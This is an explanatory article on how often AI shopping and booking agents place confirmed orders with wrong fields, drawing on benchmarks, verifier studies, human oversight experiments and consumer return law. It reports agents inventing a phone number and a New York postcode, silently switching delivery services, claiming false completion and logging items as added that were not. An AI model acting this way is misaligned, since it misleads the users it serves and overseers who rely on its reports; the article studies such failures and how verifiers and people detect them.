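A confirmation normally shows the price clearly, but not the fare's conditions. A ticket may say "Economy", which describes the cabin and can cover several fares with different rules. It may also show a fare basis, a code of letters and digits that identifies the fare and its rules. Each airline defines its own codes, so a passenger who sees QLXR3 (an invented example) has to look up the rules. If the email leaves out both the code and the rules, it won't show that the agent bought a fare with the wrong conditions.

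Standard data formats do not fill this gap. *FlightReservation*, the schema.org type for flight bookings, has fields for the boarding group, security screening and loyalty programme, but none for whether the passenger may change or cancel the flight. An airline can put this in the text of its email, but a program that reads only the structured data would not find it.

To check the fare, someone has to take its code or name from the ticket, look up its conditions and compare them with "allows changes". *Anchor* contains a similar check for suppliers' bulk prices, which in its tasks can depend on how many units the agent orders. The check takes the supplier and quantity from the purchase order, looks up the correct price in the supplier's list and compares it with the price on the order, allowing a difference of two cents or 0.01%, whichever is larger.

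GPT-5.5 failed this check in one run when it prepared a purchase of 19 units that it expected to cost $865.41 each. It noticed that the form showed $800.54 instead, and that the total had not changed when it altered the quantity. The purchase order by itself would have looked normal, since $800.54 is a plausible price. Someone reading the order could have found the mistake only by comparing it with the supplier's list, which they would not have had in front of them.

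A request for the cheapest option is even harder to check afterwards, because the confirmation shows what the user paid but not the offers the agent passed over. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, price errors were the most common errors when the task was to find the cheapest product, and some agents chose offers that were only slightly too expensive. A receipt for such an order would be accurate and give the user no reason to suspect a mistake. To check the choice, the user needs the list of results the agent saw, which the agent has to save at the time because prices change.

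A price can also change between the search and the checkout. *SkillRL* describes agents that fail to notice a new price after they select a size or colour. If the user set a $50 limit, a reader can spot this error from a confirmation showing $54. If she set no limit, the reader would also need to know the price the agent first saw.

### The six fields compared

The table gives the usual case for each field. A single order can combine several of these cases, and one seller's confirmation may show details that another's leaves out.

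| Field | Typical error by an agent | Why the seller accepts it | How it appears in the confirmation | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | Leaves a preselected option or trusts the title | Every variant is a real product in stock | Often needs decoding, from a shortened title or product code; absent if the email gives only a category | Options on the order page with options in the request |
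| Date | Clicks the wrong day or misreads 3/4 | Any future day with seats is valid | Plain if the month is in words; may need decoding if it is in figures | Date and weekday with the request |
| Passenger name | Uses a nickname or the wrong saved traveller | The site does not know who is meant to travel | Usually plain, though airline formats can need decoding | Name on each ticket with that traveller's passport |
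| Recipient | Keeps an old address or mistypes an email address | The address is valid | Plain if the seller prints the full address; otherwise absent, and a misdirected email never reaches the user | Name and address with the request; for digital tickets, also whether the email arrived |
| Quantity | Misreads a number, drops an item or keeps an unwanted extra | The order is within stock and purchase limits | Plain if the seller lists every item; partly absent if it names one item or gives only a total | Every item in the original request with the order, then every item in the order with the request |
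| Price tier | Picks the cheapest or default fare, or misreads its conditions | Every tier is on sale | Price is plain; a fare code needs decoding; conditions and rejected offers are often absent | Conditions behind the fare with the request; for "cheapest", the price with a saved list of offers |

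## How often a confirmed order is wrong

The table above lists errors that sellers may accept, but it doesn't show how often agents make them. To find the share of confirmed orders with at least one wrong field, researchers would need to compare each order that agents actually placed with its request.

Tests of web agents usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did the task correctly, rather than the share of confirmed orders that are wrong. A success rate counts both wrong orders and attempts that produced no order as failures. If an agent succeeds in a third of its attempts, the share of its confirmed orders that are wrong can range from zero, if it places no order when it fails, to two-thirds, if it places a wrong order every time it fails.

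Figures from ClawBench, Amazon-Bench and WebMall allow rough estimates of how often a confirmed order is wrong, though none of them reports that rate directly. OpenAI's figure of 13 errors in 100 prompts is less useful because the prompts mixed purchases with email and other chores.

### 153 tasks on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. The tasks include purchases, bookings, job applications and other long forms. Participants proposed tasks for websites they regularly use, and annotators turned these into written instructions. The agents worked for an invented user with a name, address, email account and fake payment card.

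On a live website, a successful test would normally place a real order. To avoid this, a person first did each task by hand and identified the commit request. When an agent attempted the task, software attached to its browser captured that request and blocked it before it reached the seller. The agent's searches, logins and form entries went through as usual.

A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each agent run with the human run. The judge received the video, screenshots, network traffic, clicks and agent's messages, plus the captured request if there was one. The agent could take a different route from the person, but a run failed if important fields had wrong or missing values.

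| Model | Runs passed, of 153 | Success rate | Travel tasks passed, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% | 0 |

Sonnet 4.6 did better at shopping, where it passed 10 of 16 tasks. No model passed 68 of the 153 tasks.

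Most of these failures would not have produced a confirmation. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and labelled each with one or more problems. Eight runs hit a system that blocks bots, seven stopped before submitting, five got stuck at login or sign-up, and three got stuck in loops. Only four had the wrong product variant, and two had invented field values.

So at most six of the 26 runs had the kind of error that could be present in a confirmed order. This resembles the hypothetical agent that often gets stuck, for which a confirmation is strong evidence that the order is right. But the researchers spread their sample across the task categories, and 26 runs are too few for a reliable breakdown.

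Agents also sometimes changed the seller. When a site blocked them, some switched from Uber Eats to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes without telling the user. If such an order went through, the confirmation would be genuine but from a company the user had not chosen.

### Chicken nuggets and an invented phone number

One task was to order a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" on DoorDash, with the fastest delivery. Sonnet 4.6 found a McDonald's and added the Big Mac for CA$8.79, then "20 Chicken McNuggets (Serves 2)" for CA$18.99. Its output described both items as correct, and it went on to the checkout. The browser then sent a request without the required cart ID, so no order went through. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a false completion.

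They also count it as one of the four wrong variants, because the judge expected two separate 10-piece boxes. Many people would say the agent's answer was better, since the task asked for one item with 20 pieces. So the run isn't clearly a case of a wrong variant, and it certainly isn't a confirmed order with one.

By contrast, the judge passed a run on the website of Make-A-Wish, a children's charity, but noted that the agent had entered a phone number, 416-555-0192, that was not in the user's data. The agent's instructions told it to stop if it lacked required information that it could not reasonably infer, and to leave optional fields blank or use a reasonable default. Most forms would accept an invented phone number in the right format. This run is much closer to a wrong-field order than the DoorDash run is, yet it counts towards the success rate. The researchers also use it as their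 example of an invented value in the breakdown of failures, so that breakdown may include runs that passed.

Another successful run also included a false detail. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, an American site, for a user in Toronto. When the site rejected his Canadian postcode, the agent entered 10001, a New York postcode, and continued through about 40 screens to the quotes. The researchers praise the run for its persistence and sensible default values. That is fair as a test of whether an agent can finish a long form, but the quotes were for a driver living in New York.

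The judge's overall record is mixed. People reviewed all the runs of two models, and their verdicts matched the judge's for 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed about 23, so they passed none of the same runs and agreed only on failures. For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic gives 47 runs that both passed, four that only the judge passed and six that only the reviewers passed.

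### More passes than captured requests

An error rate can't be calculated by dividing the correct runs by the captured requests, because the two counts are inconsistent. The eight models made 1,224 attempts, of which about 215 passed, but the software captured a final request in only 111.

There are more passes than captured requests because an agent could pass without sending the final request. For instance, if a site required a phone number for verification, the agent passed as long as it had done everything correctly up to that point. However, some of the 111 captured requests came from runs that failed.

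A captured request was not always a commit request either. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum for $46 from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. While it was filling in the delivery details, the shop's checkout sent a draft with the street address, city and phone number still empty, and the software wrongly captured this as the final request. Zhang and colleagues count the run among the seven in which the agent stopped before submitting. But the run ended after less than three minutes, when the agent was partway through typing the street name. Since a captured request can end a run, the software may have cut the agent off. Even the person's run for this task ended with a button marked "Continue to shipping", which normally comes before payment.

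Because the software blocked the final requests, no seller checked or confirmed them, and some would have failed those checks. The test can show what an agent tried to order, but not which of its orders a seller would have confirmed.

### What the captured requests contained

Later results come closer to measuring how often a confirmed order is wrong. NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), the documentation for the test's software, reports that a second set of 130 tasks became the default in May 2026. Each run now gets two scores. A program first checks whether the agent sent the right type of request to the right web address, and a language model then checks whether the request's contents fit the task. An agent that gives Uber Eats the wrong delivery address fails even if its request went to the right web address, according to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, the public leaderboard page.

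The first score is similar to counting a task as done once the seller confirms the order, and the second is similar to comparing the order with the request. The difference between them is the share of captured requests with the wrong contents. Readers can calculate the counts below from the percentages NAIL Group publishes.

| Model | Captured requests, of 130 tasks | Right, lenient judging | Right, strict judging | Share not right, lenient | Share not right, strict |
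|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 58 | 32 | 18% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 46 | 24 | 22% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 45 | 23 | 29% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 44 | 16 | 23% | 72% |

Under lenient judging, a request is right if nothing in it contradicts the task, while under strict judging it is wrong if anything is ambiguous. Opus 4.7 had 26 requests that passed lenient judging but failed strict judging, twice as many as the 13 that failed both.

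Many of those 26 orders may have been correct. A commit request does not always list the items being bought. The one in the DoorDash task was supposed to identify the cart by an ID, which does not show whether the cart holds a Big Mac. The lenient figure probably misses some errors too, because a wrong item in the cart does not contradict a request that mentions only the cart.

The lenient figure of 18% for Opus 4.7 is the closest estimate here of an error rate for orders, but it is rough. It comes from only 71 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. The tasks also include job applications and other forms, and sellers would have refused some of the faulty requests.

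Success rates also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. On the original 153 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% with OpenClaw and 56.9% with Hermes, while GPT-5.4 passed 6.5% with OpenClaw and 25.5% with Hermes. On the newer tasks, GLM-5.1 sent the right kind of request in none of its runs with OpenClaw and in 48.5% with Hermes. The best score on the original tasks is 61.4%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with Hermes.

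Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and those models probably make fewer mistakes. The agents in the original test were also told not to ask the user for approval or further information, a restriction that most people who use a shopping agent would not choose. An agent that can ask questions has less reason to invent a phone number.

### Harmful failures on Amazon

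*A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates failures that leave the user where she started, such as not buying a bag, from failures that leave her worse off, such as buying the wrong one. Its test, Amazon-Bench, has 400 requests that a language model wrote from the contents of real Amazon pages and that people then reviewed. The requests cover shopping as well as addresses, wish lists, gift cards and other features of an Amazon account.

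Seven agents carried out the requests on the live Amazon site, using a test account. A judge based on GPT-4o classified each run as a success, a benign failure or a harmful failure. For example, if a user wants to add a delivery address, failing to add it is benign and adding a wrong one is harmful. People checked 120 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.5% of them.

The agents succeeded in 42% to 60% of the runs and did harm in 4% to 9%. These harm rates understate the risk for purchases, because many of the requests were only to search or read reviews. In the group of requests that includes buying products and adding them to the cart, the agents did harm in 13% to 23% of runs.

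Those rates still include runs in which the agent changed nothing. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63.6% of this group and did harm in 15.6%. If every success involved a purchase or some other change, about one in five of the runs in which it changed anything ended in a wrong change (15.6 ÷ (63.6 + 15.6)). Across the seven agents, this share ranges from about 20% to 35%, which is roughly similar to the lenient results from ClawBench.

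The similarity may be partly a coincidence. Amazon-Bench used older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, and its harmful failures include putting an unwanted item in the cart, which the user can still remove before paying. In one such run, an agent based on Claude 3.7 was meant to add a single Coach shoulder bag. It added the bag from the search results, did not detect that this had worked, and added it again from the product page. If the agent had gone straight to payment, it would have ordered two bags, whereas a user who checked the cart first would have had a good chance of noticing the second one.

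The test counts a wrong address once, when the agent saves it, but every later order that uses that address will go to the wrong place.

The agents that succeeded more often were not always safer. Amazon's own agent, Nova Act, succeeded in only 46% of the runs but had the lowest rate of harmful failures, 4%. An agent based on o4-mini succeeded in 51% and did harm in 8.5%. In one of its benign failures, Nova Act was setting up automatic top-ups for a gift card and kept scrolling down the page looking for a save button that did not exist, when the button it needed was "Buy Now". The user would not have had her top-ups, but she would not have received a misleading confirmation either.

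### Perfect checkouts, wrong purchases

On Amazon-Bench, the agents fairly often failed without changing anything. In WebMall, the best agent had no trouble with the checkout, so its errors came mainly from earlier steps.

In *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers taken from real shops' websites. The April 2026 version has 91 tasks. In the checkout tasks, the agent gets a link to a product page and has to buy that product, filling in the delivery and billing details. In the end-to-end tasks, it first has to find the right offer. In one, it has to find and buy the cheapest offer across the shops for a particular motherboard.

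A task counts as complete only if the agent orders all the right offers and nothing else. GPT-5.4 completed every checkout and cart task when it could read the accessibility tree, a text version of the page that lists its buttons, fields and labels. It completed only six of the eight end-to-end tasks with its best settings, which included extra memory and screenshots, and five without those additions.

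With the best settings, precision (lowered by wrong items) averaged 0.875 over the eight tasks, and recall (lowered by missing items) averaged 0.8125, for totals of 7 and 6.5. The six complete tasks contribute 6 to each total, so the two failures together contribute 1 to precision and 0.5 to recall. The simplest explanation is that one order contained only correct offers but left out half of the ones required, while the other attempt got nothing right.

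The second attempt may have ended in a wrong order or in no order. If it ended in a wrong order, two of the eight confirmed orders were wrong (25%). If the agent ordered nothing, one of seven was wrong (14%). Eight tasks are far too few to rely much on either figure. The contrast with the checkout tasks is more informative, because it suggests that the agent could order almost anything correctly once someone had told it exactly what to order.

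The searches without a purchase support this. GPT-5.4 completed at most 63% of the tasks that asked for the cheapest offer and 64% of those with vague requirements. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* used the same shops and found that about a quarter of the wrong products that agents returned failed a specific requirement, such as memory size. Agents also sometimes read "more than" as "exactly".

In test shops that do not block bots, wrong choices can far outnumber unfinished purchases. In *HarnessX*, there were about four wrong choices for every unfinished purchase, nearly the reverse of the ratio among Sonnet 4.6's failures on live websites. Wrong choices would probably also far outnumber unfinished purchases in real shops if they opened their checkouts to agents, as Shopify has done for Muse.

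Agents that achieve the customer's goal more often do not necessarily order more accurately. Of the eight models that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested, Qwen3.5-35B achieved the goal most often, in 66% of trials. But its cart matched the customer's list exactly in only 49%, fifth among the models, because it tended to buy too much. It did worst on complex requests, where only 29% of its trials succeeded.

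### Counting errors in real orders

Tests can only approximate what happens when people use agents to spend their own money. Retailers and card companies could look at returns and disputes, but these don't measure wrong-field orders very well. A customer may return the shirt she asked for because it does not suit her, or keep the wrong one because returning it is a nuisance. A disputed payment may concern fraud or a parcel that never arrived. The seller would also have to know which orders came from agents.

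The company that runs the agent is better placed to measure the error rate, because it has the request and may have the pages the agent saw. It could have people compare every field in a random sample of confirmed orders with the request. If 5% of orders were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would give the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The reviewers would need a rule for cases like the 20 McNuggets, and should perhaps report them separately.

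Searching the agents' messages for signs of doubt would take less work but would miss too much. In Wu and colleagues' tests with scam websites, the agents mentioned a specific risk before going ahead in 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam deceived them, so a search would have found nothing in the other 55%. Agents may be even less likely to express doubt about an ordinary slip, such as clicking the wrong day, because no suspicious page prompts them to.

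An error rate for agents would be more useful alongside one for people. ClawBench includes a human run for every task, and people were faster, taking a median of about four and a half minutes compared with nearly ten for Sonnet 4.6. But the benchmark treats the human runs as the right answers, so they cannot show how often people make mistakes. The DoorDash task suggests that people sometimes do, or at least that two careful readers can order different things.

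People also choose wrong options when they shop from someone else's written request, as the human experts in *WebShop* did. Agents do this same job, which is harder than buying something for oneself. It would be fairer to compare the Silvas' agent with a human travel agent who had only Ana's message to work from than with Ana booking her own flight.

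## Whether a person or a model reading the confirmation finds the error

The Silvas' email has "Sunday 14 March 2027" printed in it, so their error is plainly visible. It will still go unnoticed unless the agent that placed the order, a second model, or Ana compares the email with the request.

### When the agent reads its own confirmation

An agent that rereads a confirmation can catch its own slips, but it tends to repeat its misreadings of the request. If it read Ana's "3/4" as 4 March when she meant 3 April, a confirmation email for 4 March will look correct to it, however carefully it checks.

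The agent's own notes can make an error harder to find. After a long run, they may be full of lines such as "selected the requested date", and a checker that starts from them tends to accept them as true. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a desktop agent that works mostly through code and whose results are checked without such notes. When the agent declares a task finished, the software starts a separate "finish gate", which receives the user's exact instruction but none of the agent's messages or plans, and no list of correct answers. The gate can read the machine's files and application data but not edit them. If it rejects the result, the agent has to fix the problem identified, for up to three rounds.

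The gate is good at finding work that the agent never properly saved. In one calendar import, the file in the Downloads folder had all 14 events but the calendar had only eight, and the gate rejected the result. In another task, the gate rederived the statuses of 40 sales leads from the sources and found that one came from an outdated record. The agent then corrected that status from a newer email.

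Yang and colleagues ran the system on 108 long desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, and 105 of the tasks reached the gate. The gate passed 28 of the 29 fully correct results and 68 of the 76 flawed ones, a false positive rate of 89%.

That figure slightly understates how well the gate worked. It includes only final verdicts, after the agent had a chance to repair rejected work, and "flawed" covers any result short of full marks. The gate sent back 28 tasks at least once, and six of those ended fully correct. The share of fully correct tasks was 26.9% with the gate and 23.1% without it.

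Still, most flawed results passed the gate. The explanation in *StateAct* that matters for purchases is that the gate returns to the same source as the agent, interprets it the same way and arrives at the same wrong value. In an audit of all 79 flawed results, 38 came mainly from a wrong value or a misread instruction. Hiding the agent's account from the gate keeps that account from influencing the gate's decision, but does not prevent both from making the same misreading.

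A travel date is easier to check than many of the values in these tasks, which took long chains of reasoning to work out. This kind of gate would probably catch the Silvas' Sunday flight, because the request gives the date as "Saturday 13 March", but it might well accept 4 March for "3/4".

### A second model with a list of criteria

Researchers who test web agents have long used a second model to judge recorded runs. The judge that came with the WebVoyager test bases its verdict on the run's screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the list of the agent's actions. It leaves out the final answer, which the agent may have made up.

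*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) compared both judges with a new one from Microsoft, the Universal Verifier. The comparison used two sets of runs by Fara-7B, one of Microsoft's browser agents. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people labelling each run. The table compares the verifiers' judgments with the human labels for whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

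| Verifier | Model | Failed runs passed, set of 140 | Failed runs passed, set of 106 | Successful runs rejected, set of 140 | Successful runs rejected, set of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

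The original WebVoyager judge passed about half of the failed runs. Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter, but they also rejected more successful runs. With the same model, the Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs, so most of its advantage comes from how it uses the evidence.

Before it sees the run, the verifier turns the task into a rubric, a list of separate criteria that are each worth some points. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Once the rubric is written, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. When a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier relies on the screenshot.

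One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The rubric had one criterion for identifying the product, one for finding it on Amazon and one for the purchase. The best evidence for identifying the product came from the middle of the run, and the best evidence for the purchase came from the last screenshot. The verifier took off a point because the agent had written the brand "Cardon" as "Caron".

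For the Silvas, "departs on 13 March 2027" would be a separate criterion, and the evidence for it would include the calendar and the review page. A flight on the 14th would fail that criterion even if the rest of the booking were correct. A judge that decides only whether the booking succeeded must weigh one wrong date against two correct names, a correct email address and a thank-you message. If the success page shows only an order number, the wrong date appears only on earlier screens, which the judge may overlook among dozens of others.

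A rubric can also be wrong because it includes criteria that nobody requested. In a task to find a concert and some of the performers' songs, an older rubric gave points for ticket information, an event link and Spotify links. The run failed under that rubric with 5 out of 9 points but passed under the improved one with 5 out of 6.

Other errors fit no criterion, because nobody can list every unwanted thing an agent might do. The Universal Verifier therefore checks for side effects in a separate pass. This pass caught an agent that had put a coolant sensor in the cart when the user had only asked to compare delivery options. The verifier is more lenient about the choice of seller. It accepts a restaurant booking made on a different platform from the one the user named, on the assumption that the user would not mind, so it might also accept an agent that switches delivery services without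 saying so.

All this takes work. For a typical run with 47 screenshots, the verifier made 65 model calls.

### What a strict verifier leaves for the user

The Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs, which adds work if a person has to review everything it rejects. The invented agent has 98 confirmed orders, of which 88 are right and ten have a wrong field. At the rates from the set of 106, the verifier would pass about 62 orders, all but one of them right, and flag the other 36, of which nine are wrong. The original WebVoyager judge would flag only about 15 orders, but it would pass six of the ten wrong ones.

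Having users check 36 orders to find nine errors seems reasonable when they are booking flights, but they would soon stop checking if they were buying printer cartridges.

The results for purchases could be worse, because the study's failed runs included ones that stopped early or never found the product, which are easier to reject than a completed order with one wrong field. The labels for the set of 106 also favour the Universal Verifier, because the annotators finalised them after seeing its verdicts. Against their first judgements, it still passed only 5% of failures, but it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful.

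Better agents also seem to produce failures that are harder to recognise. Rosset and colleagues rescored a larger collection of runs and treated the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. WebJudge had passed 23% of the Fara-7B runs that the Universal Verifier failed, and 49% of the failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5. For the WebVoyager judge, the share rose from 60% to 72%. No person checked these verdicts, but the pattern is plausible because a capable agent more often reaches a page that looks like success.

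### Looking behind the final screen

The Universal Verifier works from a recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) lets the verifier decide what to inspect next. The verifier lists requirements, then opens screenshots, page text, files or databases to check them one at a time. Each finding must cite a check the verifier ran. The verifier can use the agent's own report of completion to decide where to look, but never as proof. When the evidence is insufficient, a requirement stays "unknown" and the verifier can decline to give a verdict.

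In one recorded web task, the final screen showed cheap shoes and looked right, but the page's accessibility tree contained prices above the user's limit and a heading for a keyword search instead of the category page. A confirmation email with a shortened title can mislead a reader in the same way.

When VeriCUA could inspect the machine after the run, its false positive rate was 8% on phone tasks, 14% on desktop tasks and 5% on tasks in scientific software. A model that saw only the final screenshot had rates of 15%, 28% and 25%. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' wrong reports of success but left 18% to 30% of runs undecided.

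On the phone tasks, the verifier could decide 45% of runs from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases, without producing more false positives.

An outside verifier cannot read a shop's database, so recorded runs on websites are a closer match for purchases. In the 715 such runs that Sun and colleagues tested, VeriCUA agreed with the official result 82.7% of the time, slightly more than the next best judge at 81.3%. A verifier for purchases should therefore open the seller's order page whenever it can, because that page is the closest a buyer can get to the order record.

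### How people check an agent's work

People miss errors too, even paid annotators. The Browserbase annotators judged each run first on their own and again after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the filters correctly, so the annotator trusted its choice, although a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another task, the agent listed services at a UPS pickup point that appeared in none of the screenshots, but they sounded normal, and the annotator assumed they were "likely true".

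Some annotators may have deferred to a confident verdict, so some of the changes may not be corrections. The annotators also watched whole runs instead of reading receipts. Someone with only a receipt has less evidence, but is also less likely to be persuaded by a process that looks sensible.

People can believe an agent's account of a transaction even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked a web agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, and one also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a task about aquarium passes, the agent guessed the youth price for six participants, and only three noticed.

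In the second study, participants judged finished answers to factual questions with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with its claims linked to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the flowchart, participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%), and they often explained their mistakes by saying that the steps seemed reasonable. They recognised 12 (52%) with the linked text and 15 (65%) with the checklist. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the summaries, but it suggests that checking the result against the requirements works better than following the agent's steps.

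The third study shows a risk in designing such a checklist. The researchers displayed it with the full log and put a green tick next to each requirement that the log recorded as completed, even if the log was wrong. Participants' overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% with the log alone. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right ones. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

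*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied a lot. Similarly, a user who checks the price, names and order number on a confirmation would still miss a wrong date.

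### Carts, hotel bookings and unstated wishes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people check agents on five tasks each, including planning a trip and filling a grocery cart. Participants usually compared the last screenshot with what they expected and went back through the steps only if something looked wrong. In one trip-planning task, the agent's list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July. Someone who read only the list would have had no reason to doubt the date.

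Participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error, for example because the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, so we would expect few misses.

An extra item in the cart is easier to recognise. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 70% of people noticed and corrected one when they did the task themselves. Cuvin and colleagues' participants did worse with such additions. When participants in the first study supervised an agent instead, they often accepted its actions without intervening.

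People know what they meant, which gives them one advantage over any model that checks the order against the written request. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against it. Similarly, Ana might not realise that she wanted a checked bag until she reads "no checked bags". No model could find that error from her message, because the message doesn't say she wanted one.

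None of these studies measured how often people notice a wrong date or size in an ordinary confirmation. The closest figures for comparing two records field by field come from a much older job, typing data from paper forms into a computer.

### Checking by eye and typing twice

Psychologists have compared two ways to catch typing errors. In visual checking, a person looks back and forth between the form and the screen. In double entry, someone types everything a second time and the computer marks any differences.

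Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to visual checking, double entry or no check, and had them enter 30 data sheets each. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check.

In *Visual Checking*, Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012) tested 188 participants and found that double entry corrected more errors than checking by eye, even after they controlled for the extra time double entry takes. This is probably because a person checking by eye can skip a field without noticing, while a person typing has to read every one.

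In a later experiment, participants looked for errors that others had made, which is closer to checking somebody else's order. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry again did substantially better than visual checking. When it failed, participants had made the two typed versions match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes added new errors. An agent does much the same thing when it checks an order against its own summary of the request.

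Ana would surely do better than these students, because she has one booking to check for her own trip, while they worked through many sheets of research data that meant little to them. The comparison still suggests that software should find the differences and the user should decide what to do about them.

### The request beside the order

A good check puts the user's original request next to the order, one field per row, and marks every difference. The request should be in the user's own words, because the agent's paraphrase may already contain the mistake. The order details should come from the seller's page or email.

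If the email leaves out a detail, such as the fare conditions, the software should label that row "not shown". A tick there would give Ana the kind of false confidence that participants had in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. The software should also mark any field it had to interpret, such as "3/4", so that Ana can catch a misreading that the model shares with the agent.

For one or two fields where a mistake would be expensive, the agent could use a form of double entry. It could ask Ana to pick her travel date again before it shows her the booking, and let ordinary code compare her answer with the booked date. If they differ, she should check her plans for the trip to find the right date rather than just change her answer to match the booking. Doing this for every field of every order would be tiresome, but picking a flight date again takes only a few seconds.

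The same comparison works on the review page, where it can still prevent the order. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants supervised simulated agents, including one that filled a shopping cart, with checks either during the task or only at the end. They finished 13.5% faster on average with the earlier checks, and 39 of them preferred those checks.

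## What a wrong order costs to undo and who pays

Checking no further than the confirmation is reasonable if mistakes are cheap to reverse. A shirt in the wrong size can usually be returned, but fixing a flight booked for the wrong day may cost more than the original ticket, and a bank transfer to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

### Goods

The 2011 EU directive that requires sellers to confirm contracts also lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a buyer does not have to prove that an agent made a mistake. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. British law has nearly identical rules. An amendment to the directive, which applies from 19 June 2026, requires EU sellers to offer a way to withdraw on the website or app where they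 sell.

US federal law gives buyers no general right to return goods bought online. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule, which covers some sales at people's homes, excludes purchases made entirely online. Buyers therefore depend on the shop's own policy, and an agent that looks only for the lowest price may pick a shop that doesn't accept returns.

A wrong order is cheapest to fix before it ships. Amazon's UK terms let customers cancel most orders for free until the company sends the dispatch email.

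A wrong address can prevent a buyer from using her right to return an order. An EU seller may withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that the buyer has posted them, and a buyer whose parcel went to her old flat doesn't have the goods to post.

The right to withdraw also excludes food that spoils quickly and goods made to the customer's specifications. A birthday cake with the wrong name on it is excluded on both grounds. A grocer may refund 15 bananas out of goodwill, but the directive does not require it.

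Buyers have better protection against some unwanted extras. If an EU seller adds a paid option by default and the customer has to reject it, for example by unticking a box, the customer can get that payment back. This would cover a preselected warranty that an agent left in the cart, but not a warranty the agent chose itself.

### Flights, rooms and events

The EU right to withdraw does not cover passenger transport. It also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a specific date, because the seller may not be able to resell a cancelled booking. In a 2022 case about the ticket agency CTS Eventim, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exclusion can apply to tickets bought through an agency if the organiser would bear the cost of a withdrawal.

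For flights, the US Department of Transportation has a more helpful rule. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either let her cancel within 24 hours without penalty or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. An airline that offers the hold does not also have to refund a ticket already paid for. The rule applies to airlines and not online travel agencies, although many agencies offer something similar.

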